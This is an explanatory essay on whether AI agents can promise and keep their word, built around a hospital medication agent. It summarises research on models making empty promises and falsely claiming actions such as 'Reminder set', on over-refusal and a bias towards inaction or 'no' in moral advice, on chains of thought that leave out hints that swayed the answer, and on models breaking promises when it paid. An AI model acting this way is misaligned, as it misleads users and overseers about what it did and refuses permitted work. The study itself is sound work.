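The agent's sentence easily meets some of Searle's conditions for a promise. It has to be about the speaker's own future act, and Searle counts refraining as an act, so leaving doses alone qualifies. "The pharmacist will look at this tonight" would not qualify, because nobody can promise what someone else will do. A speaker can, however, promise to see that it gets done. The words also have to be ones that English speakers use to make promises, and they are.

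Two conditions concern what the listener wants and expects. First, she must prefer that the speaker do the act, and the speaker must believe that she does. Otherwise, the utterance is closer to a threat or a warning. The nurse normally wants the agent to wait for approval, but she might not if a patient's kidneys are failing and no pharmacist is answering. Second, it must not be obvious to both of them that the speaker will do the act anyway. In Searle's example, a happily married man who promises his wife that he won't desert her in the next week is more likely to worry her than to comfort her. If the nurse knows that the hospital's software rejects every unsigned edit, the agent's assurance is also pointless and might make her wonder whether the check has a gap.

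The remaining conditions seem to require a mind. The speaker must be conscious of what it is doing, and must not be joking or acting in a play. It must intend to do the act, intend its words to put it under an obligation, and intend the listener to recognise all this from the words. Researchers who study the internal states of language models would have to work out what an intention in one would be.

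A con man who promises to repay a loan has still made a promise, even if he never meant to pay. Searle allows for this by requiring only that the speaker take responsibility for intending to do the act. So if the agent has no intentions, that alone would not stop its sentence from being a promise, but the lack of anyone who could take responsibility would. Searle calls the undertaking of an obligation the essential feature of a promise, and on Keshet's or Véliz's view the medication agent cannot undertake one. The nurse would then be hearing a promise that nobody had made.

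The list does not include being able to do the act. Searle saw no need for that condition because he thought that anyone who intends to do something must believe they can. But the belief may be false. Mendoza objects in *Reply to John Searle’s Conjunctive Conditions for Non-defective Promising* that a promise can be sincere and still defective, because sincerity does not guarantee that the speaker can deliver. A surgeon may sincerely promise to operate on Friday without knowing that the operating theatre will be closed. This happens to people occasionally, but it is a routine risk for a language model, because what the model can do depends on the software around it, and its input may contain no information about that software.

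### Promise, prediction or report

The agent's words could also be a prediction about its own behaviour, or a report of a rule that the hospital gave it. Searle, in *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*, separates promises from predictions and reports partly by "direction of fit", which he illustrates with a story from Elizabeth Anscombe. A man goes round a supermarket with his wife's shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he takes. They leave with identical lists. If both lists say "bacon" but the man took pork chops, the detective can correct his mistake by changing the word. The shopper cannot, because his shopping was supposed to match the list.

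A promise expresses an intention, like the shopper's list, while predictions and reports express beliefs, like the detective's list. The difference becomes clear when something goes wrong.

| The sentence as a | In other words | After an unsigned dose change |
|---|---|---|
| Promise | "I undertake to wait for approval" | The conduct was wrong, and someone has to answer for it |
| Prediction | "Going by how I work, I will wait" | The forecast was wrong and needs revising |
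| Report | "My instructions tell me to wait" | The report may still be true, since a system can have an instruction and not follow it |

The nurse can check something different under each reading. She can ask the hospital to show her the agent's instructions, or compare the agent's forecasts with the action log. These forecasts may be useful, since Fenoglio cites studies in which models showed some ability to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. He does not count such forecasts as commitments, but on a ward, an accurate forecast could be more useful than a genuine promise that a tired junior doctor forgets.

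For current systems the prediction and report readings seem the safest, because neither assumes that the agent can owe anybody anything.

### Writing the promise down

Computer scientists who build multi-agent systems, in which several programs deal with each other, wanted a notion of commitment that they could use without looking inside the programs. Singh (1999), in *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, developed an influential one, which treats commitments as social and defines standard operations on them. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, use a version with six parts:

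c = ⟨x, y, φ, α, ρ, δ⟩

The debtor *x* owes the creditor *y* the action *α* once the condition *φ* holds, within the time window *δ*, unless *ρ* releases the debtor. For the medication agent, it might look like this:

| Part | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Debtor (*x*) | The model, the vendor or the hospital |
| Creditor (*y*) | The hospital pharmacy |
| Condition (*φ*) | The agent has prepared an edit that changes how much of a drug a patient gets per day |
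| Action (*α*) | Get a pharmacist's electronic signature |
| Release (*ρ*) | The chief pharmacist withdraws the rule in writing |
| Time window (*δ*) | Before the edit takes effect |

Filling in the table means deciding some things that the original sentence leaves open. If the condition is stated as a daily amount, the agent can't get round the rule by halving the interval between doses. The hospital probably doesn't want the nurse to be the creditor, although she is the obvious choice because she asked the question. A creditor can normally release the debtor, so the nurse could excuse the agent from waiting at three in the morning.

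*A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning* also describes the life cycle of a commitment. A commitment stays conditional until its condition *φ* becomes true, and it expires if the condition fails. Once *φ* is true, the commitment is "detached", so the debtor owes the action outright. It is satisfied if the action happens, and violated if the debtor abandons it after it is detached. An auditor could follow most of this in the action log and the signature records without settling what the agent intended. But the notation does not show that a debtor can owe anything, since someone could enter even a cash machine as *x*.

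### Who the debtor is

Suppose the vendor replaces the model overnight, and the new one changes a dose without approval. If the sentence was a promise, it is not obvious who broke it.

One candidate is the running instance, the session that produced the sentence. It is the nearest thing to a speaker, but it ended when the nurse closed the window. Another is the model's weights (its parameters). They last longer than a session, but the same weights may serve hundreds of hospitals with different instructions and tools. After the replacement, they sit unused on a server and have changed no doses. The old model also could not have bound the new one, because one agent cannot directly commit another, a standard result in the theory of commitments that Tang and colleagues cite.

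That leaves the companies and the hospital, which outlast any model and can clearly have obligations. Singh (2019), in a set of lecture slides titled *Service-Oriented Computing*, describes delegation, in which a new debtor takes over a commitment while the old one "remains ultimately responsible". If the vendor is the original debtor and each model is only its delegate, the vendor remains responsible when a model is replaced. Andras and colleagues describe a similar advantage in trusting firms. A car buyer does not need to trust every worker who made a part, and a firm can outlive all of them. Searle rules out promising other people's acts, but the vendor can promise to *see to it* that whatever model it installs waits for a signature.

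But the vendor has to make that promise, and it is doubtful that a sentence its software generated for a nurse does so. A clause in the contract would be much clearer. The vendor and the hospital could also agree that certain assurances displayed by the agent count as the vendor's own. Searle thinks promising already works through rules of the form "X counts as Y", much as crossing a line with the ball counts as a touchdown. Such an agreement would give the vendor a strong reason to control which assurances its model generates.

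Even if a future model could be bound by a promise, its weights alone would not determine whether it could keep that promise. A model with the same weights may be able to set a reminder in one hospital but not in another.

### Promises that nothing can carry out

In one respect, a promise not to act is easier for an agent to keep than a promise to act, because an agent can't change a dose while nobody is running it. Suppose the nurse is waiting for a potassium result and the agent replies, "I'll let you know when it comes back." A plain chat system runs only when someone sends it a message, so she will never get the notice unless the hospital has given the agent a way to start up when the result arrives. If it hasn't, a refusal would have been better, because the nurse would then have checked for herself.

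Tang and colleagues call this an *empty commitment*. They count a promise as feasible if some sequence of steps available to the agent would carry out the action when the condition holds and within the time window. A promise can be infeasible because no tool does the job ("I'll email you" with no email), because the agent will not be running at the time, or because it depends on a person the agent cannot involve. A feasible promise also needs *anchoring*, meaning the agent calls the right tool before its turn ends. If an agent has a scheduler but replies "I'll remind you at nine" without using it, the promise is unanchored. A related failure is the false claim, such as "Reminder set" when there is no reminder.

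An operator can detect all of these from a single reply and a list of the agent's tools. Broken promises are different because the system could have done what it said, so the operator has to wait to see whether it does.

The experiment used 293 requests in English, such as to set a reminder, call back or remember something for next time. Just over half came from hand-written templates, and the rest from collections of voice commands and customer-support messages. Each request went to the models in five setups. One had no tools, and another had only basics such as a clock and a calculator. Each of the other three added a scheduler, a memory or a ticket system for human staff. In half the runs, the model's instructions included a short paragraph stating whether it would run again or remember anything, and in the rest they left this out. The model played a general assistant in some runs and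 a support agent for a utility company in others.

They tested four open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen and Ministral families. All are small by current standards, at 8 to 14 billion parameters. When set up as general assistants with no tools and no information about their situation, these models failed in 45.9% of responses, making an empty commitment in 37.2% and a false claim in 8.7%. The worst model, Ministral, failed in 59.7% and the best, Qwen, in 35.5%. GPT-6.1 Sol, a frontier model from OpenAI, failed in 4.4% and usually explained that it could not do what the user asked.

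With no tools, and averaged over both roles, the small models failed on 82% of requests to remember something but on only 19% of requests to watch for an event, the kind the nurse made. Their failure rate on real voice commands was 26%, half the rate on the templates. This suggests that the 45.9% depends heavily on the mix of requests. That figure also comes from conversations in which every user asks for something to be done later. Such promises were rare in chat logs from 2023 and 2024, mostly because few users made such requests.

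Giving the small models tools only partly solved the problem. With a scheduler, they failed in 14.8% of responses, and about a third of their promises were still empty, mainly because they promised to email or remember things. When they had the right tool for a promise, they failed to use it 7.6% of the time, excluding replies that mainly asked the user for details.

Tang and colleagues tried three fixes. The least demanding was the paragraph of facts. The next was an instruction card under which the model had to call the right tool immediately or say that it couldn't help. The most demanding was an automatic checker that examined each reply and had the model rewrite the bad ones. A model could avoid every empty promise by refusing every request, so the researchers also measured over-refusal, in which a model declines something it could have done. The table shows the changes for the small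 models, in percentage points.

| Fix | Failures, no tools (45.9% before) | Failures, with scheduler (14.8% before) | Over-refusal, with scheduler (6.9% before) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stating the facts | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Instruction card | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check and rewrite | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

Over-refusal is impossible with no tools, since there is nothing the model could have done. Checking and rewriting looks best overall, although it raised over-refusal by 5 points with the memory tool. It also never makes the missing tool call, which would matter on a ward. The nurse would learn that the agent isn't watching for the potassium result, but the rewrite wouldn't make the agent start watching.

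GPT-6.1 Sol was also the judge. It extracted the promises from every reply and answered questions about each one, though fixed rules decided most questions of feasibility. As a check, two people labelled 300 of the small models' replies. The judge caught 92% of the failures they found, but only 69% of the replies it flagged were failures by their labels. In the other flagged replies, it had often mistaken a polite refusal or a question for a promise. If all such disagreements were false alarms, the 45.9% would fall to 31.5%, which is still high.

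The 4.4% figure is less certain because the frontier model graded its own replies, and the human check did not include them. The frontier model also ran with different settings from the small models. Lenient grading probably doesn't explain all of such a large gap, but the exact figure deserves little weight. A hospital that runs a small model on its own computers, perhaps to keep patient data on site, should expect results closer to those of the small models.

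### How much a promise should change an estimate

Now suppose that the promise is feasible, and the nurse only wants to know how likely the agent is to keep it. Imagine 100 medication systems, of which 95 will comply with the pharmacist rule and 5 will not. Before the agent displays anything, her estimate should be 95%. Bayes' rule tells her how to update it:

P(comply | promise) = P(promise | comply) × P(comply) / P(promise)

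If all 100 systems promise to comply, the result is 1 × 0.95 / 1, which is still 95%. The promise gives her no information, because any of the five bad systems would have made the same one. If only half of the bad systems promised, the systems that promised would include 95 good ones and an average of 2.5 bad ones, and her estimate would rise to 95 / 97.5, or about 97.4%. It would reach 99% only if no more than about one in five bad systems promised.

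A promise can even lower the estimated chance that a system will do what it promises. If cautious systems tend to avoid promises, so that only 76 of the 95 good systems make one while all five bad systems do, the estimate falls from 95% to 76 / 81, or about 94%. If a system has no means of doing what it promises, the estimate starts at zero and no promise can raise it.

Tang and colleagues found that when nobody told the small models about their situation, they made a promise in 39.5% of responses without tools and 32.9% with a scheduler. Suppose a user thinks an assistant is equally likely to have a scheduler or no tools, and then sees it make a promise. The chance that it has a scheduler falls from 50% to about 45%, partly because models with a scheduler often set the reminder and had nothing left to promise.

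Refusals were more informative. Qwen, which over-refused the most, declined or redirected 53.6% of requests when it had no tools, but declined only 15% of those it could have handled with a scheduler. Given the same even odds, a refusal from Qwen would raise the chance that it really can't help to about 78%. This figure is approximate because the two percentages cover somewhat different requests. The nurse therefore has reason to take "I can't do that" more seriously than "I will".

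### When costless words inform

Promises often carry little information because the speaker gives up nothing by making them. Economists call such messages "cheap talk" if they also bind nobody and the listener cannot verify them at the time. In the classic analysis, published in 1982, Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that cheap talk can be informative if the speaker and the listener want similar things, but that it gets vaguer as their interests diverge, until it conveys nothing.

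In a simple version of their model, the vendor advises the hospital on how many hours a week pharmacists should spend checking the agent's work. The vendor knows the right number, but the hospital knows only that it lies between 0 and 10, with every value equally likely. Each side's loss grows with the square of the difference between the number the hospital chooses and the number that side wants. If both want the right number, the vendor can state it and the hospital can believe it.

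Now suppose that the vendor always wants one hour less than the right number, because heavy checking makes the product look bad. If the hospital believed exact figures, the vendor would understate them, and if the hospital added an hour to compensate, the vendor would understate them by more. The hospital therefore can't rely on exact figures, but it can rely on a vaguer message. The vendor can say "light checking" when the right number is below 7 and "heavy checking" when it is above, and the hospital then chooses the middle of that range, 3.5 or 8.5 hours. When the right number is exactly 7, the vendor would like 6, which is equally far from both. Below 7 it prefers 3.5 and above 7 it prefers 8.5, so it has no reason to lie. If the vendor wants at least 2.5 hours less than the right number, even the vaguer message is unreliable and the hospital should ignore the advice.

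Whether the theory applies to the medication agent itself is less clear, because it assumes a speaker who chooses words for their effect. Training can produce something similar without any such choice. If the people who rate a model's replies prefer reassuring ones, training will make reassurance more common whether or not it is true, and good and bad systems will learn the same sentence. Where the agent does pursue a goal that conflicts with the rule, such as clearing overdue prescriptions, its assurance that it will wait deserves less weight than its report that it cannot read a scanned chart. (Tang and colleagues cite experiments in which models did break promises that they could have kept when it paid to do so.)

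### Who pays for a broken promise

A promise becomes better evidence if making it costs more for those who will break it. For example, the vendor could post a bond that it forfeits if the agent changes a dose without approval. Suppose the contract is worth £200,000 a year to the vendor and the bond is £1 million. A vendor whose system has a 2% chance of a breach expects to lose £20,000, so it can accept. If the chance is 40%, the expected loss is £400,000, which is more than the contract is worth in a year, so the vendor should decline. If this kept out four of the five bad systems in the earlier example, the nurse's estimate would rise to 99%.

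This works only if the hospital notices breaches. If it catches only one in four, the careless vendor expects to lose just £100,000 and will sign too. The bond then distinguishes the two vendors no better than a free promise would.

Reputation can do the same job with fewer resources when the parties deal with each other repeatedly. Game theorists have shown that cooperation can then be stable even among selfish players, if they value future dealings enough. Andras and colleagues suggest that users could rate AI systems and switch providers, but they also ask who decides what counts as trustworthy behaviour and how to deal with fake reviews. After a model update, the new version can also benefit from a reputation that an older one earned. And a hospital that has built one agent into all its charts may find it hard to switch.

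The hospital could also take away the agent's permission to edit orders after a breach. The vendor might lose money, and the nurses and patients would lose a service. The model would probably lose nothing, and it would not learn from the breach unless developers retrained it on the incident or someone described it in the model's input. Removing the permission is still worthwhile because it prevents another breach.

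Andras and colleagues also cite a model of guilt in which agents that punish themselves for wrongdoing help cooperation spread, and they suggest that AI systems could express guilt through apologies that require giving something up. But they concede that, for now, any appearance of emotion in a machine deceives the user. If the medication agent displayed remorse and nobody gave anything up, the remorse would be cheap talk too.

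For now, people and organisations bear the penalty when a machine breaks a promise. This limits what a promise backed by a penalty can show about the machine. A bond shows how confident the vendor is, but an overconfident vendor that has tested its agent only on quiet day shifts would post one too.

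## Whether stated moral reasoning is what drives the choice

The nurse could ask the medication agent for its reasons to try to find out whether it responds to the danger to a patient or has only learned to leave the dose field alone. Suppose the agent recommends a lower dose for a patient with failing kidneys and explains, "Her kidneys clear this drug, so the usual dose would build up and could harm her." The explanation is medically correct, but three things could still be wrong.

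- The agent may have reached the right answer for no moral reason. It might recommend a lower dose of this drug for almost any elderly patient, because most discussions of the drug in its training text end that way.
- The stated reason may not have produced the answer. If a doctor's note in the chart already said "probably reduce", the agent may have followed the note and generated a medical justification to go with it.
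- The agent may misapply a sound reason. With the next patient, it could quote the right rule and the right laboratory result and still recommend leaving a dangerous dose alone.

Researchers have a different test for each problem. They can change the details of a case to see which ones affect the answer, plant a known influence to see whether the explanation mentions it, or check whether the conclusion follows from the written steps.

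### Right answers for no moral reason

In a 2026 roadmap, Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities name the facsimile problem. UAB describes the roadmap based on an interview with one of the team, the philosopher Joshua May. Language models' training text includes the moral test questions that experts wrote for people, along with commentary on them, so a good score may only reflect recall. The team proposes new questions that no training text has discussed, written to keep a model from predicting which answer people want. One example involves artificial insemination and a very unusual family relationship.

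They also want evaluators to ask the same question in several formats. They cite a case in which models gave opposite answers to identical questions in multiple-choice and short open-reply formats. Oh and Demberg (2025) found in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* that even relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change a model's judgment. They concluded that earlier findings about how closely models agree with people on moral questions no longer hold.

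Another difficulty is that many considerations bear on a moral case, and their importance depends on context. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong but may be fine when planning a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference. The team therefore proposes test questions whose details can be swapped, some morally relevant and some not, much like the invented charts that differ only in the kidney results or only in the names.

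Real cases also contain a lot of irrelevant detail, as a patient's chart does. Kilov and colleagues found that models did better than non-expert people on standard short cases, which present the morally important facts neatly. When the researchers buried those facts among irrelevant ones, several models did worse than people.

Such tests are hard to score at scale, because using another language model as the judge assumes that the judge has the ability being tested. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) avoids this by checking only whether a model picks out the same moral features after changes that shouldn't matter. The test cases vary by type of moral concern and by social setting, from close relationships to distant ones. But a model that listed "risk of harm" for every case would be perfectly stable, so the test needs to be combined with changes that *should*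 alter the answer.

The roadmap's last difficulty is that moral norms vary between cultures and areas of life, so evaluators may have no single correct answer to score against. The team suggests a global effort to develop tests for particular cultures. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compares models' advice on real dilemmas with human judgments. The models agreed with people when most people agreed with each other, but when people disagreed, the models did not reflect the range of opinion and relied on a narrower set of values. Prompting the models to consider more values substantially reduced the gap, which suggests that they could express these values but tended not to.

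*Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus et al., 2025), a study by Anthropic of its own Claude models, used a language model to extract the values Claude expressed in about 308,000 conversations that involved some subjective judgment. It found more than 3,000 distinct values, and the mix depended on the task. For example, "healthy boundaries" was common in relationship advice, and "historical accuracy" in questions about controversial events. This could be the sensitivity to context that the roadmap calls for, or Claude could be reproducing how people usually write about each subject, and counting the values in the text cannot show which.

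### Opposite advice on the same case

Suppose a nurse is deciding whether a patient with failing kidneys should stay on a drip. In one version, the drip will end at midnight unless she renews it, and she asks, "Should I renew it?" In the other, it will keep running unless she stops it, and she asks, "Should I stop it?" An adviser who says no both times has recommended ending the treatment in the first version and continuing it in the second. The patient's condition is the same in both, so it cannot be what determined both answers.

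Psychologists call the preference for doing nothing *omission bias*, and people have it too. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) tested for it in four models from 2023 and 2024: GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. According to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025), the first experiment gave 13 moral dilemmas and 9 conflicts between self-interest and the common good to the models and to a representative sample of 285 Americans. The second used reworded dilemmas and 474 new participants, and the third used everyday problems based on posts to a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly.

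The models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of someone who hates their job but helps many people by doing it. On such questions, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25% of the time when it meant carrying on as before.

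The models also tended to answer "no" whatever the question. In the Reddit cases, switching a question between doing something and not doing it shifted people's answers by an average of 4.6 percentage points and the models' answers by 9.8 to 33.7 points.

Omission bias may be defensible. Many philosophers think that causing harm is worse than allowing it, and a cautious adviser might leave an existing order in place because the doctor who wrote it knew more. Under the pharmacist rule, the medication agent should also do nothing by default. But these arguments don't justify a bias towards the word "no", because rewording a question doesn't change the actions it describes or whom they affect.

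Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) report the closest thing to a recent replication in *OMIT the Action*. They rewrote dilemmas from an existing collection in two versions so that, as with the drip, doing nothing led to one outcome in the first version and the opposite outcome in the second. They had a language model answer each pair in the role of five kinds of moral philosopher, and kept the 218 dilemmas on which at least two roles consistently favoured opposite outcomes. They then gave those dilemmas to eight models without assigning a role. The table shows how often each model recommended doing nothing in both versions, acting in both, or the same outcome in both.

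| Model | Nothing both times | Action both times | Same outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 29.8% | 4.6% | 65.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.1% | 5.0% | 45.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 27.4% | 8.4% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 16.5% | 1.4% | 82.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |

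Random answers would favor the same outcome half the time, and three of the eight models were about that consistent or slightly less so. Within each family, the larger model (the number before the B is its size in billions of parameters) was less prone to inaction. Gemini almost never recommended doing nothing both times, but it often recommended acting both times, which is just as inconsistent.

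These numbers overstate how common the problem is, because Lee and colleagues deliberately chose difficult dilemmas. Averaged over the eight models, the rate of double inaction was about 30% on the chosen set and about 17% on a random sample of all valid dilemmas. Answering "no" always meant doing nothing, so a model that favours the word "no" would get the same score as one that favours inaction. Most of the eight models are well behind the best current ones, but the five additional frontier models that Lee and colleagues ran also showed more double inaction on the chosen dilemmas than on random ones, so newer models have not eliminated it.

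### Why readers' approval is not enough

People tend to rate models' moral explanations highly. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), 299 American adults rated moral evaluations by people and by GPT-4 without knowing which was which. They rated GPT-4's reasoning higher than people's on almost every dimension, including virtuousness and intelligence. Dolan mentions another study in which people rated models' advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than an expert ethicist's.

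An older system called Delphi shows that agreement with human judgment can prove little. Jiang and colleagues trained it in 2021 on about 1.7 million human judgments of everyday situations, and human raters accepted more than 92% of its verdicts on new situations. People who tried the public version soon found that adding "if it makes everyone happy" could make Delphi approve of something terrible that it had condemned. Most of the test situations presumably didn't include a phrase like that, so the high score did not reveal the weakness.

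Readers see one answer at a time, and neither "no" about the drip looks wrong on its own, so they can notice the inconsistency only by comparing the two answers. Readers also cannot see the computation behind an explanation, so their ratings measure how good the reasons are, not whether the model used them. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers and found that most evaluations check whether models' verdicts match human judgments.

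Human approval may have helped to create the biases. In their last experiment, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The chatbot version, which was fine-tuned towards what the company and its users considered good behaviour, showed strong omission and yes–no biases. The version before fine-tuning did not, and neither did one that other researchers had fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. This is only one model family, and chatbot training changes many things at once, but the result is a reason to doubt that ratings alone can fix the problem. Maier told Dolan that ratings are "insufficient to detect and avoid problematic biases".

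### Reasons that did not produce the answer

Faithfulness is the degree to which a system's stated reasoning reflects the process that produced its answer. It is hard to measure because nobody knows the whole process. Researchers get round this by planting a hint, so that they know at least one thing that influenced the answer. The usual test has four steps:

1. Give the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
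2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different option, such as a remark that a professor thinks the answer is C.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Read the chain of thought, the reasoning text that the model writes before it answers, and count how often it mentions using the hint.

Some answers would have switched to the hinted option anyway, because a model's answers vary from run to run. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with four options each, and 40 answers switch to the hinted option while 10 switch to the other two, about 5 to each. Then about 5 of the 40 switches were probably chance, and the hint probably caused the other 35. If 10 of the chains of thought mention the hint, the corrected rate is 10 / 35, or about 29%, compared with an uncorrected rate of 10 / 40, or 25%.

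The best-known study of this kind is *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic. They tested six types of hint on two reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%. When the prompt presented the hint as information from unauthorised access to a system, the rates were 41% for Claude and 19% for R1. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions. Further training that rewarded only correct answers raised the rate at first, but it levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on a harder one.

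Both models came out in early 2025, and newer ones have long since replaced them, so these percentages are now mainly of historical interest. The test counts only cases in which a planted hint changed the answer, so a rate of 25% does not mean that three quarters of all the model's reasoning was false. The hints were also simple enough to use without written working. If a hint took many steps to decode, a model might have to write them out, which would make the hint's influence visible. The questions tested knowledge and reasoning, not ethics.

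Still, the study showed that a long and sensible chain of thought can leave out the thing that changed the answer. This limits what developers can learn by monitoring the chain of thought as a safeguard. The hospital could test for this problem itself by taking a hundred invented charts, adding a note to each that the senior doctor prefers to leave the dose alone, and counting how many recommendations change. If 30 change and only 8 of those explanations mention the note, the staff would know that the explanations often leave out the influence of senior doctors. If none change, the staff would have evidence that the senior doctor's preference doesn't affect the recommendations, which would be a better result.

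Researchers can also alter the reasoning itself. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short, paraphrased them or inserted mistakes, and checked whether the final answers changed. If a model gives the same answer even after researchers insert a serious mistake, the written reasoning probably had little influence on that answer.

Lee and colleagues found some evidence that in moral cases it matters whether a model answers before or after reasoning. They tried four prompts to reduce omission bias. Asking the model to reason step by step, or to state a moral principle before applying it, reduced double inaction on average. Asking for a tentative answer, then an argument against it, and then a final answer made things worse, as did asking the model to imagine the opposite version of the case. Lee and colleagues suggest that a model that gives an early "no" may then generate reasons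 to support it. This is plausible but explains only part of the result, because the prompt about the opposite version did not ask for an early answer. The two helpful prompts also made models more likely to recommend action both times, so part of the improvement came from replacing one inconsistency with another.

### Sound reasons, misapplied

A system can also be influenced by good reasons and still draw the wrong conclusion from them. *Evaluations of AI Moral Reasoning Still Miss Half of the Picture* (2026), a position paper, distinguishes the moral value problem, whether models reflect human moral priorities, from the moral norm problem, whether they can work out what those priorities require in practice. It argues that researchers have made good progress on the first and neglected the second. A medication agent could give patient safety the highest priority and still fail to work out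 what that requires when a patient misses a dose.

RIET Lab built a small benchmark to test how well models apply a moral principle to a case, and ran twelve frontier models on it. The models scored low, but follow-up experiments suggested that much of this was due to the output format and the framing of the task rather than an inability to reason.

The most detailed evidence on this kind of failure comes from poker, where researchers can compute a reference answer. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) had language models play Texas Hold'em and checked separately whether a model's stated decision followed from its reasoning and whether the model then did what it had decided.

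The test uses two numbers. *Equity* is roughly the player's chance of winning the hand. *Pot odds* compare the price of staying in with the money available:

pot odds = amount to call / (pot + amount to call)

If a player must put in 10 chips to stay in and the pot holds 50, the pot odds are 10 / 60, or about 0.167. Under the rule in the prompt, the models were to fold if equity was below the pot odds, raise if it was more than 0.05 above them, and otherwise call. They had to write their equity estimate, the pot odds, the rule and their decision on separate lines, followed by the action itself.

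In one poker hand, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote an equity of 0.42, pot odds of 0.167 and the correct rule. Under that rule, it should have raised, because 0.42 is well above the threshold of 0.217. It called instead, giving as its reason that its hand had only "marginal strength". A medical equivalent would be an agent that writes "reduce the dose if kidney function is below 30" and "kidney function is 24", and then recommends no change because the patient seems stable.

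Wang counted such decisions as misapplications of the rule. Other errors came from bad estimates of equity or occurred in hands too close to the threshold to be very informative.

| | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek-Reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| Action contradicts the stated decision | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Misapplied rule, as a share of fully labelled decisions | 11.3% | 3.1% |
| Errors from bad estimates | 37.8% | 51.5% |
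| Errors from misapplying the rule | 33.4% | 8.4% |
| Errors in close cases | 28.8% | 40.1% |

In Wang's study, the models almost always did what they had just decided. Inferring decisions from the free text of the reasoning instead gave a mismatch of 26.4% for Haiku, mainly because the reasoning mentioned several possible actions and the software picked out the wrong one. As with RIET Lab's benchmark, a good part of the apparent failure came from the measurement method.

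All but one of Haiku's 218 misapplications were more cautious than the rule. Wang attributes this to hedging and supports the explanation with an experiment in which telling the model to apply the rule mechanically, without caveats, cut misapplications from 13.9% to 6.8% of decisions. So the model could apply the rule correctly more often than it did without that instruction.

The poker rule makes the result harder to interpret. When there is nothing to pay, the pot odds are zero, so the rule requires a raise with any hand that has more than a 5% chance of winning. Few good players would do that, so some of Haiku's "misapplications" may have been better poker than following the rule. The rule also makes cautious errors more likely, because a player who should raise can only go wrong by being less aggressive. The model still stated one rule and acted on something else, but its hedging may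 have been either a defect or a sensible reaction to a crude rule. On a ward, those two explanations would call for opposite responses.

Poker also lacks most of what makes moral cases difficult, such as conflicting duties and disagreement about what counts as a good outcome. The close match between decisions and actions may not carry over either, because the model in Wang's experiment wrote its decision immediately before the action, in the same response. The nurse gets her assurance hours before the agent edits anything, and the experiment did not test whether systems keep promises and follow instructions over such gaps.

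A hospital could still use the method by requiring the medication agent to write the laboratory value, the rule and the decision on separate lines, and having ordinary software check that the value matches the chart and that the decision follows from the value and the rule. This would catch misapplied rules, but it would not show that the agent used those lines to reach its decision. An agent that followed the senior doctor's note instead could still fill them in correctly whenever the note was right.

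### People rationalise too

Good evidence supports Brophy's point that people also make up their reasons afterwards. In an experiment Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly preferred the pair on the far right. They said they chose it for its quality, and nobody mentioned its position.

People do not always notice when their stated moral opinions are reversed. In 2012, Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg asked people to rate their agreement with moral statements, then used a trick questionnaire to reverse the meaning of some statements the participants had already rated. About two thirds of participants accepted at least one reversed answer as their own, and about half argued clearly for the opposite of their original view at least once.

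If moral agents had to give accurate accounts of what caused their choices, many people would not qualify. An unfaithful explanation therefore does not show that a system cannot be a moral agent. Excluding machines requires another argument, such as Keshet's about commitment or Véliz's about feeling.

The comparison with people helps the nurse much less, because hospitals know how doctors behave from training records, supervision and years of experience. A bias in a widely used model could also affect hundreds of hospitals at once, while a doctor's hidden bias affects only that doctor's patients. Models are easier to test, though. In an afternoon, a hospital can give the medication agent the same patient a hundred times, changing one detail each time, without the agent remembering the earlier versions, which is impossible with a doctor.

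## Whether systems do what they say they will do

Even a system that could keep its word may not do so. The medication agent may start a new session, face an impatient doctor or be switched to a different underlying model after it assures the nurse and before it handles the next prescription. Researchers use the term *say-do gap* for the difference between what a system says it will do, or says it is doing, and what it does. Four studies from 2026 measured this gap in very different ways.

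### Strong commitments under pressure

Kang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, came closest to the nurse's situation. They wanted to know whether an agent behaves the same after its operator swaps the model but keeps everything else, as when the vendor replaces the medication agent's model overnight. They wrote a short persona, which described rules as non-negotiable, and three invented memories of resisting pressure. They gave these to three open-weight models: GLM-5.3-Flash, Gemma4-31B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Each run had three steps:

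1. Ask the agent how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure.
2. Present a workplace scenario with several options, only some of which comply with the rules. Most scenarios add pressure, such as a deadline, a manager's demand or an argument that the rule doesn't apply.
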